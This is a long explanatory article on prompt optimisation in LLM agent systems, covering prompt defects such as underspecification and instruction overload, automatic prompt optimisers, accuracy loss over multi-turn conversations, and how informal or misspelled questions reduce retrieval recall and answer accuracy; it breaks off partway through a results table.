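# Prompt Optimisation in LLM Agent Systems

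## What counts as a prompt in an agent system, and how can it be unclear?

Prompt optimisation means rewriting the text that directs a language model so that the model does its task better. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; a chatbot's answer is one such continuation. A prompt is any text given to the model to direct it, such as a user's question, a page of standing rules, a few worked examples or the description of a tool. In software built on LLMs, prompts do much of what code does in other software. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts to source code, except that people write prompts in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and the model can produce different outputs from the same input.

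Most such software calls a model more than once. A pipeline is a fixed sequence or graph of model calls and ordinary code in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. Each model call is a step with its own prompt. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) writes a step as Y = f(X; θ), where X is the text from earlier steps, Y is the text the step produces, and θ is everything a developer can adjust. θ has a numerical part, chiefly the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and a textual part, which is the prompt. Many developers rent their model from another company and cannot change its weights, so they mainly adjust the text. A very common pipeline is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents related to a question and the model answers with those documents in its input.

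An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing its own next action until a task is done, rather than following a fixed sequence. Most actions are calls to tools, which are pieces of ordinary software such as a web search or a program that sends email. The model writes a request and the surrounding code carries it out. Some systems use several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a research task and gives each part to a subagent with a written brief. A trace is the record of every input, output and tool call in one run of any of these systems. Nearly all of it is text, so a person or another model can read it to find where the run went wrong.

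### A question that needs two searches

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests a program for improving prompts on several systems, one of which answers factual questions from Wikipedia. The questions come from HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 that require reasoning over more than one document. One of them is "Simone Benedetti plays for a team that currently competes in which Serie?", where Serie means a division of Italian football. Answering it takes one search to find the player's club and another to find the club's division.

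The pipeline starts by searching with the question exactly as the user typed it. A first model call summarises the passages that come back. For Benedetti, the summary includes the club, Virtus Entella, and a note that the passages leave out the division. A second call uses the question and this summary to write a new search query, in this case "What Serie (league level) does Virtus Entella currently compete in?" After the second search, a third call summarises the new passages, and a fourth answers the question from the two summaries.

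Before any optimisation, the instruction for the second-search step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Probably nobody wrote it by hand, since it has the stock form that DSPy, a programming framework for such pipelines, generates from the names a developer gives to the inputs and outputs. *DSPy* (2023) contains several sentences in the same form, including one for school arithmetic problems.

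The model receives more than those nine words. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) prints the full text sent to the model at one step of a similar DSPy pipeline, which checks claims instead of answering questions. This text contains a list of input fields, a list of output fields, a template that marks each field with a label, and a sentence stating the objective. It does not include the prompts of the other steps. If the objective is only the bare instruction, a step like the second search gets precise guidance about form and almost none about purpose. Apart from the field name `summary_1`, nothing in its input suggests that a search engine will receive the output or that the query should look for what the first search missed.

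### Where the wording sits

The user's request comes from outside the system, so the developer cannot fix its wording in advance. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and confirmed 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the programmer wanted. In one class of those episodes, 44.10% involved a consequential gap in the programmer's prompt, such as not saying how far a change should reach.

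Standing instructions go into the model unchanged on every call. They can be as short as the nine words above or run to more than a thousand lines. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) measured the standing instructions of three coding agents as they stood in February 2026: 245 lines for Google's Gemini CLI, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1,490 for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's instructions grew as one subsystem after another added its own rules.

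Tool descriptions are prompts too, but they are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. An agent chooses a tool without access to its code. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, the model receives a server name, a tool name, a description and a list of the parameters the tool accepts. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models pairs of email tools that differed only in one parameter name. When they renamed the field `to` as `recipient_id`, the models picked the renamed tool in 1–10% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. When they renamed it `receiver`, the models picked the renamed tool in 35–51% of trials. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the requests supplied email addresses.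 Parameter names can therefore affect a model's choices, and much of this text is careless. Across 10,831 MCP servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found 73% repeated tool names and thousands of cases with wrong parameter meanings. In the Benedetti pipeline, ordinary code runs the searches, so no model reads a tool description. The description would matter if the pipeline were rebuilt as an agent with a search tool.

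Briefs are the most unusual of the four because a model writes them during the run, and usually no person sees them before they take effect. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could send short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's remedy was a fuller brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic also warns in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) that findings one subagent needs from another must pass through the orchestrator, and that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

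Other text also reaches the model, such as retrieved passages, notes saved from earlier sessions and previous turns of a conversation. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, uses the broader term context engineering for managing all of this text. Most of it informs the model rather than directing it, but it can sometimes act as an instruction, because the model processes trusted instructions and untrusted passages through the same mechanism.

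### How a prompt can be unclear

The most common complaint about prompts is that they leave something out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, such that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Its example is a trip adviser whose instructions cover tone and budget but not visas, so some answers mention entry rules and others don't. In the Benedetti pipeline, the nine-word instruction doesn't require the new query to look for the missing fact. A query that only rephrases the user's question follows the instruction as well as one that names Virtus Entella, but it will most likely retrieve the same passages as before.

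Ambiguity is a different fault, where the words are there but have more than one reading. Tian and colleagues give the example "Make it better", which leaves a model to choose what to improve. The word "currently" in the Benedetti question is a subtler case, since it could refer to the day the user asks or to the date of the Wikipedia copy that the pipeline searches. Clubs move between divisions, so the two readings can have different answers.

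A prompt can also contradict itself. Suppose a developer tells the second-search step to keep every name from the question in the query, and a colleague later adds that the query must not repeat anything from the question. No query about Benedetti can satisfy both. Mason found a similar clash in a real product, Claude Code, whose instructions included a general section with the words "ALWAYS use" about a to-do-list tool called TodoWrite, and sections on saving and submitting code with the words "NEVER use TodoWrite". An ordinary program with a comparable clash might fail to compile. A model follows one rule or the other without an error message, and may follow a different one next time. Mason counted four such contradictions among 21 problem patterns, and estimated that a simple automatic check could have caught 20 of the 21. He labelled the patterns by hand from the text, so his work shows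 that the clashes exist but not how often they spoil a run.

Order and format cause trouble even when every requirement is present and consistent. If a rule about the summary sits in the middle of seven retrieved passages, the model may treat it as part of a passage. If the second-search step wraps its query in a polite sentence, the search engine will use the whole sentence as the query. The framework's labelled markers exist largely to prevent the second problem, because ordinary code can extract the text between two markers and discard the rest. Tian and colleagues list an undefined output format as a separate defect, because a program that expects structured data breaks when it gets a paragraph.

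Writing everything down to avoid omissions can lead to the last defect, too many instructions. Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks and checked how well models met them. When each requirement was stated alone, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and the smaller Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict with another. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%.

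*Instruction Capacity* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the number of rules by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of independent word-replacement rules, so that no rule could conflict with another. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. All of these models are from 2024, and newer ones can probably follow more rules, but the same kind of limit applies to them. If a developer adds a rule to the second-search step after every question it gets wrong, the model will eventually have to follow forty other rules along with the one about football divisions.

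Tian and colleagues describe a related fault, the overloaded prompt, which packs several tasks into one call. An example would be a single prompt that asks a model to search, summarise, search again and answer. People build pipelines in large part to split such prompts into steps.

### Rewriting a question, rewriting an instruction

People use "improving the prompt" for two different operations. Query rewriting changes the wording of one user's question before the system searches or answers. For example, a program might turn the Benedetti question into "Which club does Simone Benedetti play for?" before the first search. This happens at run time, usually adds an extra model call for each question, and affects only the question being rewritten.

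A prompt optimiser is a program that improves standing instructions in advance by proposing new ones, scoring them on examples and keeping the best. These instructions affect every later question, so a bad one damages every answer until somebody notices, whereas a bad rewrite of one question damages only that answer. In the notation of Agrawal and colleagues, the optimiser holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the set of prompts Π that maximises the average of μ(Φ(x; Π), m). Here x is a task, Φ is the whole system, m is the information needed for marking, such as the correct answer, and μ is a score between 0 and 1. A budget limits the number of runs. Unlike query rewriting, prompt optimisation needs examples and a way to mark them. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 questions for training, 300 for choosing among versions and 300 more for the final test.

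Either operation can be manual or automatic. A user who rephrases a question after a poor answer is rewriting a query by hand. Developers also mostly revise standing instructions by hand. Yang and colleagues describe how they start with a short prompt, watch for bad behaviour, add an instruction, and repeat. This tends to fix only the failures that somebody happened to see. Yang and colleagues divide automatic methods into "static" tools, which rewrite a prompt without running it, and "dynamic" ones, which run each version and compare scores. Only the dynamic kind is a prompt optimiser in the sense used here. Tool descriptions can be optimised the same way. Anthropic built an agent that tries out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrites its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

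The second-search step involves both operations. It writes a new query for each question at run time, but its own instruction stays the same, so changing that nine-word instruction changes every query that follows. Agrawal and colleagues' optimiser replaced the nine words with a page of advice on finding missing documents. Anthropic fixed the semiconductor briefs in a similar way, by changing the lead agent's standing instructions on how to write briefs rather than editing the briefs themselves.

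## How much does an unclear prompt cost a single model call?

A researcher can measure the effect of leaving a requirement out of a prompt by running the same task many times, with and without the sentence that states it, and counting how often the output meets the requirement. Yang and colleagues did this with their 60 requirements, which covered three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions for an online shop. About a third of the requirements came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o generated the rest, partly by listing what could go wrong and partly by examining the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then read each list, and a requirement from GPT-4o stayed in if at least one of them marked it as important. The requirements are therefore plausible ones, such as reminding a traveller about visas, rather than the known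 needs of one real product.

### Leaving a requirement out

Each test prompt consisted of a one-line description of the task and ten of its 20 requirements. Yang and colleagues arranged the 20 requirements in a ring and made one prompt from every run of ten neighbours, which gave 20 prompts per task. Each requirement appears in ten of these prompts and is missing from the other ten. If models meet the visa requirement more often in one half than in the other, a longer list can't be the reason, because every prompt lists ten requirements.

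To mark the outputs, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a short program or a checking plan for each requirement, and GPT-4.1 mini carried out the plans on every output. A person checked 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6%.

The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

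The models mostly guessed conventional requirements. They filled in 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only to some inputs. A warning about bad weather is conditional, for example, because it matters only for some places and dates. The format figure is shaky because only five of the 60 requirements were about format, while 24 were conditional. Published prompts seem to focus on the wrong requirements. The models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from these prompts, and only 14.3% of the requirements taken from them were conditional. The Benedetti pipeline's second-search step lacked a rule to look for whatever the first search missed. That rule depends on what the first search returned, so it is probably also hard to guess.

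A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement with one prompt may miss it with another. The success rate for unstated requirements varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice that for stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from clashes between them. When Yang and colleagues removed every requirement that clashed with another, the standard deviation fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but stayed above 7% for unstated ones.

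A model's guesses about unstated requirements also change when the model is updated, and a developer using a hosted model may never learn of the update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three versions of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

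Reading a few outputs is a poor way to catch this. Suppose a requirement applies to a fraction p₁ of inputs, the model violates it in a fraction p₂ of those, and the reader notices a fraction p₃ of the violations. To see at least one violation with probability p, the reader needs

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − p₁p₂p₃)

outputs. For a requirement that applies to 20% of inputs, with violations half the time and a reader who misses nothing, a 95% chance takes 29 outputs. If it applies to 5% of inputs and the model violates it one time in five, it takes 299. A developer who reads a dozen outputs after each change has about an 11% chance of catching the second problem.

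Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, but the models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements on those tasks. The share of requirements that a prompt can safely omit therefore depends on the task. The results also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Later models probably guess more, since o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed more than Llama did.

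### Writing everything down

Stating every requirement can also reduce compliance. Putting 19 requirements into one prompt lowered GPT-4o's compliance by about 14 points, to 85.0%. That is still a smaller loss than the average loss from omitting a requirement, so it is usually better to state a requirement the model wouldn't guess. The loss was uneven, with 37.5% of the requirements losing over five points in the crowded prompt. Some requirements interfered with each other. In 11.4% of pairs, adding one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. For example, asking for code explanations that a beginner can follow competed with asking for a description of the error handling.

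An average per requirement also overstates how well the model does, because a product usually needs each answer to meet all of them. If each of 19 requirements had an 85% chance of being met and the misses were independent, only about 5% of answers would meet all 19. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how often 15 models met every constraint in a prompt, using one to 12 constraints that a program could check. The strongest model's rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Misses tend to cluster in the same answers, though. With eight constraints, one model met individual constraints about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of answers, compared with less than 0.1% if the misses had been independent.

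Newer models have the same problem, but at a larger number of instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models on prompts with 10 to 160 simple rules, such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model gave a flawless answer. But even a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent misses, would give a flawless answer less than 2% of the time. Also, none of the five is its maker's strongest model.

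Models differ in how their accuracy starts to fall as instructions are added. *Instruction Capacity* summarises a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68% of the 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped quickly, while GPT-4o declined exponentially. A developer who works with a reasoning model may therefore add rules for months without seeing any harm before performance drops sharply.

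*Instruction Capacity* also describes work by Harada and colleagues in which, with ten instructions per prompt, a model judge passed 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21.3%. Yang and colleagues relied on model judges for many requirements, so their numbers may also be too high. Their human check makes an error that large unlikely, but the programmatic tests are the safer guide to the joint rate.

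### Choosing what to leave out

If models meet many requirements without being told to, and a long list makes them miss others, then removing the right lines should improve a prompt. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 19-requirement prompts with Llama-3.3-70B. They compared their own two optimisers with two existing tools, OpenAI's static prompt optimiser and COPRO, a dynamic optimiser in DSPy. COPRO's score came from a model that rated how well each output followed the prompt, from 1 to 10.

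Their first optimiser, COPRO-R, differs from COPRO only in how it scores a candidate prompt. It uses the average rate at which outputs meet all the requirements, including any that the prompt omits. Its prompts grouped related requirements, ordered them more logically and sometimes dropped a few.

The second, which they call Bayesian, leaves the wording alone and decides only which requirements to include. It treats each requirement as a switch, so that a prompt becomes a string r = (r₁, …, rₙ) of ones and zeros, and it looks for

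r* = argmax f(r), where r ∈ {0,1}ⁿ

and f(r) is the same average rate. With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible prompts, and the budget allowed nine. The search therefore uses a standard method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which divides the combinations it has tried into better and worse ones and then favours settings that are more typical of the better group.

The table gives the average rate at which outputs met the requirements, with the prompt's length in brackets. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

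| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4% (342) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) |
| OpenAI's tool | 77.4% (765) | 79.8% (1,233) | 84.5% (664) |
| COPRO | 80.4% (351) | 78.5% (234) | 86.8% (207) |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) |
| Bayesian | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian optimiser 3.8, but neither gained a full point on travel advice. The Bayesian optimiser roughly halved the length of the prompts. It dropped 77.0% of format requirements, compared with 52.8% of requirements overall, which is consistent with models often meeting format requirements without being told. One test used a real website-building prompt with 25 rules, shared by a user of the Cursor coding tool. The Bayesian optimiser cut that prompt's length by 72% and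 raised compliance from 44.1% to 47.4%, while COPRO-R lengthened it and reached 53.5%.

Part of COPRO-R's lead over COPRO comes from its larger budget, since checking every requirement costs more per candidate. When Yang and colleagues let COPRO run for 60 rounds instead of nine, so that both methods spent about $5, COPRO came within 0.2% of COPRO-R on code explanation. The detailed score seems mainly to help COPRO-R find a good prompt in fewer tries.

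A shorter prompt may also miss some requirements after a model update, because the Bayesian optimiser removes those that a particular model meets by default, and an update can change those defaults. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the omitted requirements as well as the stated ones, and choosing again which to state after each change of model. This matters more now that developers write shorter prompts for newer models.

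### Wording and layout

Two prompts with the same content can produce different results. Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr (2023) changed only spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy moved by up to 76 points on some models of that time, as Eliav recounts. That was the most extreme case, but it persuaded many people that layout was important. A year later, He and colleagues compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. They found that no format was best everywhere and that more capable models were less sensitive to format.

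Eliav's own results for 2026 models were similar for lists of rules. Markdown gave no model a reliable advantage, and one Qwen model did better with plain text. With 160 rules, moving them from the standing instructions to the user's message affected four of the five models at least as much as changing the format did. The move helped two models and hurt two. Format mattered more when the model had to find facts in a long document. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between the best and worst layouts of the same facts. Developers can't predict the best layout from general advice, so those with long inputs have to test layouts on the model they use.

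Rephrasing a prompt still affects performance too. *Instruction Capacity* cites a test by Dong and colleagues that gives a model several close variants of the same task and credits it only if it solves them all. Under this rule, GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its ordinary score, the smallest loss of any model, and the largest loss was 61.8%. Some of that loss comes from the scoring rule rather than the rephrasing, because a model is less likely to succeed several times in a row than once.

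### Requirements that arrive one message at a time

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) found that models perform much worse when a user leaves something out of the first message, even if the user adds it in a later one. This happens even though each reply in a chat is a separate model call that receives the whole conversation so far.

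The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests covering six tasks, which were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o split each instruction into pieces and rephrased them so that each made sense alone, and the researchers checked and edited the result. They then joined the pieces into a bulleted prompt and discarded the instruction if this prompt scored less than 80% of the original's score, since that would suggest that the splitting had lost information.

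One of the problems in Laban and Hayashi's (2025) preprint asks how long a boy will take to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Four more pieces add his sister as the opponent, his hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting.

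GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and its best answer determined its score. This rule favours the split version because a model may get several attempts.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when instructions were split across several messages than when they were given complete in one. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the models received the same pieces as one bulleted prompt, they kept 95.1% of their score with the complete instructions, so rephrasing the instructions into pieces explains little of the loss.

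Laban and colleagues divide the loss into aptitude and reliability. They ran each instruction ten times per model and condition. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, close to the model's best, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average drops from 90% to 60% on ten instructions. If it now solves six of them every time and never solves the other four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0, so the loss is in aptitude. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, aptitude and unreliability are both 90, so the loss is in reliability. The actual results were much closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

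The definitions make this result more likely. On the four tasks marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so a model that drops from ten successes to two shows no loss of aptitude. The 16% loss of aptitude means that models rarely became unable to solve a problem. The rest of the loss is in consistency, which would still matter to a user who runs the conversation once.

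Early answers seem to be part of the cause. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Later answers also grew 20–300% longer than answers to complete instructions, as if the model kept building on its first guess. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models make assumptions early and fail to drop them. These are correlations, though, and models may tend to answer early on some of the harder problems.

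*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested whether the loss comes mainly from the model's attachment to its own earlier guesses. Li, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. If the loss did come mainly from that attachment, this should have recovered most of it, but the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On right-or-wrong tasks, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. It helped a lot with tool calls and hurt with code, where earlier drafts are probably useful. The test may understate the effect, because a user's answer to a question from the model makes less sense once the question is gone. Still, much of the loss seems to come from having the requirements scattered over several messages.

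On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. Restating everything in one last message raised the score to 76.6, while repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised it to 65.3. Warning the model in its standing instructions that the conversation would be incomplete improved results by about 1%. Unreliability was still about 30 points with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Copying all the requirements into one new prompt worked much better, with a score of 90.9, and Laban and colleagues advise users to do this when a conversation goes wrong.

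The loss also depends on the task. When the preprint split a translation job into messages of two sentences each, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse, because a later sentence doesn't change the translation of an earlier one. In the snowball problem, by contrast, every new fact changes the whole answer.

### The same test on newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python. Li and colleagues report a similar trend with a stricter score that counts only the final answer. On their 0–1 scale, GPT-4o lost 0.193 and Grok 4.5 lost less. GPT-5.6 Luna, about two years newer than GPT-4o, lost 0.137, which is nearly a third less than GPT-4o. These losses cannot be compared directly with the 39%, which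 is a relative loss.

The gap persists in other tests. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several messages than its single-message performance would suggest. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave ten models factual questions in pieces, without search, and the overlap between their answers and the correct ones fell by 17%. Adding search improved the answers but did not close the gap.

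Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve this. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. The paper uses a second model to turn the user's messages into one explicit instruction, which reduces the loss considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trained five models to behave in a split conversation as they do with a complete prompt, which closed most of the gap between the two.

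The training result suggests that much of the loss comes from a habit of answering too early, which a model can unlearn. Unlearning it helps only when the user eventually gives the missing information. The simulated users in that study were also unusually easy to work with, as they never changed their goals, took back anything they had said or went off topic.

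## How does a badly worded question become a retrieval error and a wrong answer?

A language model can often work out what the user meant by a misspelled question. In retrieval-augmented generation, however, a search component gets the question first, and it compares text far more mechanically than the model does. It passes a few passages to the model, which usually cannot tell that a better one exists. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a pipeline with a single search cannot recover from a bad first query.

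### Matching a question to passages

A program cuts the documents into short passages in advance. The search component then scores every passage against the question and returns the few with the highest scores.

Word matching scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives a shared word more weight if few passages contain it, so in a search for Virtus Entella's division, "Entella" gets far more weight than "compete". BM25 therefore works well for names and product codes, and it takes little compute. It does badly when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing, such as "physician" and "doctor". Typos cause the same problem, because BM25 treats "Entela" as a different word and the most useful word in the question no longer matches.

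Vector matching starts with a small neural network that turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector. Training has taught the network to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The question gets a vector q from the same kind of network, and the score of a passage with vector d is usually

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Vector search can connect "physician" with "doctor". But the question's vector represents everything in the question, including a greeting or an apology, and the network that produces the vector works best on text like its training data. Many systems run both vector search and keyword search and merge the two rankings, since the methods tend to fail on different questions.

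Either way, the retriever returns only a few passages from a very large collection. The collections in one of the studies below hold between 2.68 and 14.91 million documents. A rewording that barely changes the scores can move the right passage from fourth place to ninth, and a model given only the top five passages will not receive it.

Researchers measure this with recall at 5, the share of relevant passages that appear among the first five results, averaged over questions. If each question needs one passage, recall at 5 is also the share of questions for which the evidence reached the model. If each question needs two, as in HotpotQA, a recall of 50% could mean that half the questions got both passages or that every question got only one.

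### From a missed passage to a wrong answer

Let R be the chance that the search finds the evidence a question needs, a the model's accuracy when it has that evidence, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Every question falls into one case or the other, so

P(correct) = R·a + (1 − R)·b

Suppose a is 0.85, b is 0.25 and R is 0.60. Accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.61. If users' wording lowers R to 0.45 and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 0.52. The loss is the fall in R multiplied by (a − b), or 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. Recall falls by 25% and accuracy by only about 15%, because the model still answers some questions from memory.

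The value of b can be high for questions about well-known facts. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool of 12 agent systems with a program that writes fake documents on demand. The agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was false. The value of b is lower for more obscure documents. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six strong models correctly answered an average of 11.2% of questions about a collection of PDF files without seeing the files. With b at 0.11, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by 11 points instead of nine. A missed passage therefore reduces accuracy more when a company searches its own internal files than it does in these Wikipedia tests.

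Questions that need two searches are more likely to fail. For the Benedetti question, R is the chance of finding the player's club multiplied by the chance of then finding the club's division. If each is 80%, R is 64%. If a badly worded question lowers the first to 60%, R drops to 48%, even though the second stays at 80%.

In practice, a and b can fall along with R, because the model also reads the badly worded question. A test that scores only final answers can't separate these effects. Tang and colleagues note that such a score doesn't distinguish evidence the search missed from evidence it found but the model didn't use.

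### Informal, polite and misspelled questions

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured how much a question's wording matters when its meaning stays the same. They varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of 5,000 questions from each of four datasets: PopQA and EntityQuestions, which contain simple questions about people and things, and MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which come from real Bing and Google searches. GPT-4o mini wrote the informal, hard-to-read and polite versions. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" To vary the grammar, programs added random typos or translated the question into Afrikaans and back.

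The researchers ran every version through two vector search components, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, and gave the top five passages to nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Recall at 5 fell by an average of 16.7% with Contriever and 13.3% with ModernBERT. All drops given from this study are relative. By type of change, translation errors caused the largest drop, at 19.56%, and politeness the smallest, at 6.48%. The largest single drop was 40.41%, for informal questions on MS MARCO with Contriever, where recall fell from 0.25 to about 0.15. ModernBERT's recall on the same questions started at 0.40 and fell by only 15.55%.

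The 40% figure is a worst case and may overstate the harm to users. The study measures recall by whether a passage contains the expected answer word for word, and its main score for answers also uses word-for-word matching. On informal MS MARCO questions, the largest Qwen model lost 20.72% by that score but only 4.05% when GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The two methods mostly agreed on PopQA, so those results are more reliable.

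On PopQA, answer quality fell by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% when the models answered from memory. Each figure is relative to that system's own score on the original questions, so retrieval may still have given better answers overall. The larger relative drop with retrieval is consistent with the formula when R falls along with a and b.

Some of the rewordings changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, translation turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", and a search for the wrong name is bound to do worse. Two people checked a sample of 250 questions and found that between 86.7% and 100% of rewrites kept their meaning, depending on the type of rewrite. The translation results, which are the largest on average, are therefore probably a little too high as a measure of wording alone.

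Larger models helped with some variations. On hard-to-read PopQA questions, the performance loss shrank from 22.35% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 16.25% with the 72-billion one. On translated questions it stayed at about 33%. A better model can extract more from poor passages, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from them and that it didn't learn in training.

Cao and colleagues also tried two common additions to the search step on PopQA. In one, hypothetical-document expansion, a model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage. Excluding translated questions, this raised ModernBERT's recall by 2.61% on reworded questions but lowered it by 5.43% on the original ones, so the gap between them narrowed mostly because recall on the original questions fell. On translated questions, recall fell by 11%.

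Reranking worked better. A second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for a short list. Reranking raised recall by 16.56% on reworded questions and 7.40% on the originals, though recall on reworded questions was still lower. The study also found that typos cut Contriever's recall by 22.2% among the top five passages but by only 12.0% among the top 100, because the right passage had often slipped down the list, where a reranker could still find it.

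### How much of the loss comes from the search?

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate the search component's errors from the model's. They built 12 pipelines by pairing each of four search components with each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a biomedical collection. The researchers made five altered versions of each question: one with redundant information, one in a more formal tone, one made ambiguous, and two with typos, in 10% and 25% of the words. The redundant version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" asks for the dates and then describes the festival at length, including the "picturesque city" that hosts it.

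The table gives recall at 5, in percent, for one search component that uses vectors (BGE) and one that uses word matching (BM25).

| Dataset and search | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | Typos 10% | Typos 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
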